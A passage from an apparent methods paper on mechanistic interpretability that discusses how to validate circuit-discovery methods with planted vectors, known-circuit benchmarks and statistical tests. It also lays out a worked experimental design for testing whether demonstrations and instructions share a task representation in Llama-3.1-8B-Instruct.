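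A researcher can measure how often a method finds a shared representation by planting one and searching for it. For example, they can take the vector that demonstrations of a task produce and add it to runs that have only an instruction, so that both kinds of run contain it. Repeating the search with the vector at 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its natural size gives the method's sensitivity at each strength. The researcher can also divide the vector among several tokens or layers to mimic a distributed representation.

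The number of plants limits how high a sensitivity this can establish. By the same one-sided bound as for zero successes, finding all 59 of 59 independent plants supports a sensitivity of at least 95%, while finding 12 of 12 supports only 78%. A plant may also be easier to find than a representation the model learned by itself, so sensitivity to plants is probably an upper limit on sensitivity to learned representations.

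Researchers can instead test methods on a model whose mechanism they know completely. Some such models are compiled, meaning software turns a short program into a transformer's weights. Others, such as those in the InterpBench collection, are trained to implement a given circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a model of the second kind to complete a sentence with the right name. They scored methods by AUROC, which here is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. They also measured how closely the circuits found in GPT-2 reproduced its behaviour, with 0 as the best score.

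| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of connections, in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching of single connections did worse than random scores on the known circuit but gave the best result on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of single connections predict their joint effects poorly. A study that used it to compare the circuits for two styles of prompt might report differences caused by the method. The benchmark has only one known circuit of this kind, so the ranking of methods might change with another.

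The measure used to judge a circuit can also mislead. The usual measure is faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when the researcher replaces the signals from everything else. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked which one better matched the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated methods on four language-model tasks, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

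The failure rate depends on the replacement signals. In a task that requires completing a year so that it comes after another, the worse of two edited circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs when the signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues attribute this to context distortion, meaning that the retained components receive inputs they would not normally get. Restoring some of the model's normal signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors. However, they also judge which circuit is better by agreement under replaced signals, which is an imperfect test of which circuit is the true mechanism.

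These errors matter because people often argue for separateness by finding the best circuit for each style and reporting that the circuits differ. If the score often ranks the wrong one of two similar circuits higher, it could select different circuits for two styles that use the same mechanism.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, checked their tests on known mechanisms before applying them to circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models. The tests assess whether a circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it eliminates the ability, and whether it has unnecessary connections. Two compiled circuits passed all three. Of the four discovered circuits, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two passed none.

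Two of these tests take the desired result as the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not study how often a bad circuit would pass because there was too little data. The compiled circuits show that the tests accept good circuits. Planting faulty circuits would also show how reliably the tests reject bad ones.

### A worked design

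A practical way to test whether demonstrations and short instructions share a linear task representation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be to use 32 families of three tasks, such as naming a country's capital, currency and language. Each query has a different answer under each task, so successfully swapping task representations would change the answer. All prompts would end with the query and an arrow. The researcher would keep only tasks that the model performs well with both demonstrations and instructions.

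Before collecting data, the researcher fixes the class (subspaces of up to eight dimensions) and the site (the residual stream at the final arrow). If three tasks each had one fixed state, those states would differ along at most two directions, so eight dimensions leave room for states that vary between prompts. The researcher also fixes two margins, counting cross-style transfer as negligible if $\tau$ is below 0.1 and as sharing if it is above 0.5.

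For each family, the researcher trains a subspace for each style and a joint one, as described above, on one portion of the prompts. The researcher uses a second portion to choose the layer and the number of dimensions, and a third to measure the results. The third portion contains wordings, demonstrations and queries that were not used in the search. The researcher then erases each style's subspace to test for a double dissociation.

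The controls cover the errors discussed above:

- Swaps within each style show that the search can find a working subspace.
- Random subspaces, rescaled so that the swap moves the state equally far, show how much any disturbance of that size does.
- Swapping the complete state helps to detect dormant pathways.
- Repeating the search with scrambled task labels, and on a copy of the model with random weights, shows whether the maps are too flexible.
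- Planting the demonstration vector in instruction runs measures sensitivity to a shared representation.

The unit of analysis is the task family, because tasks within a family, such as those about countries, have much in common. Suppose the average $\tau$ is 0.04 in both directions, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between families. With 12 families, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be 0.04 + 1.796 × 0.15/√12 ≈ 0.12, above the lower margin. With 32 families, it would be 0.04 + 1.696 × 0.15/√32 ≈ 0.085, below the margin. If the search finds the plants in all 32 families, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its sensitivity at that strength is 91%.

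| Result | What the researcher could write |
|---|---|
| Swaps within one style do no better than random subspaces | "The search found no working subspace for instructions, so it cannot test whether the two styles share one." |
| The search also succeeds with scrambled labels or random weights | "The maps were too flexible for their success to be evidence of sharing." |
| $\tau$ is below 0.1 in both directions, and the search finds the plants | "At the final arrow, no subspace we found with up to eight dimensions transfers these tasks between styles with more than 9% of the effect within a style." |
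| The same, and erasing each style's subspace harms only that style | "The model also uses a different linear subspace for each style at this site." |
| $\tau$ is above 0.5 in both directions, and the controls fail | "The two styles share a linear representation that has at least half of the effect within a style." |
| $\tau$ is above 0.5 into instructions and below 0.1 into demonstrations | "Instruction prompts respond to the demonstration code, but instructions do not produce it strongly enough to transfer." |
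| Both intervals lie between 0.1 and 0.5 | "The two styles share part of the representation." |
| An interval crosses a margin | "The data do not settle how much the styles share." |

"Below" and "above" refer to the limits of the interval, not the average. The third sentence is also true only if the plants are a fair stand-in for a natural representation.

The lexical task heads can be used to check that assumption, because both styles activate them in this same model and they write to the last token, where this design searches. The researcher could include several of those tasks. If the search found nothing shared on them, it would be missing a common representation for which there is already good evidence.
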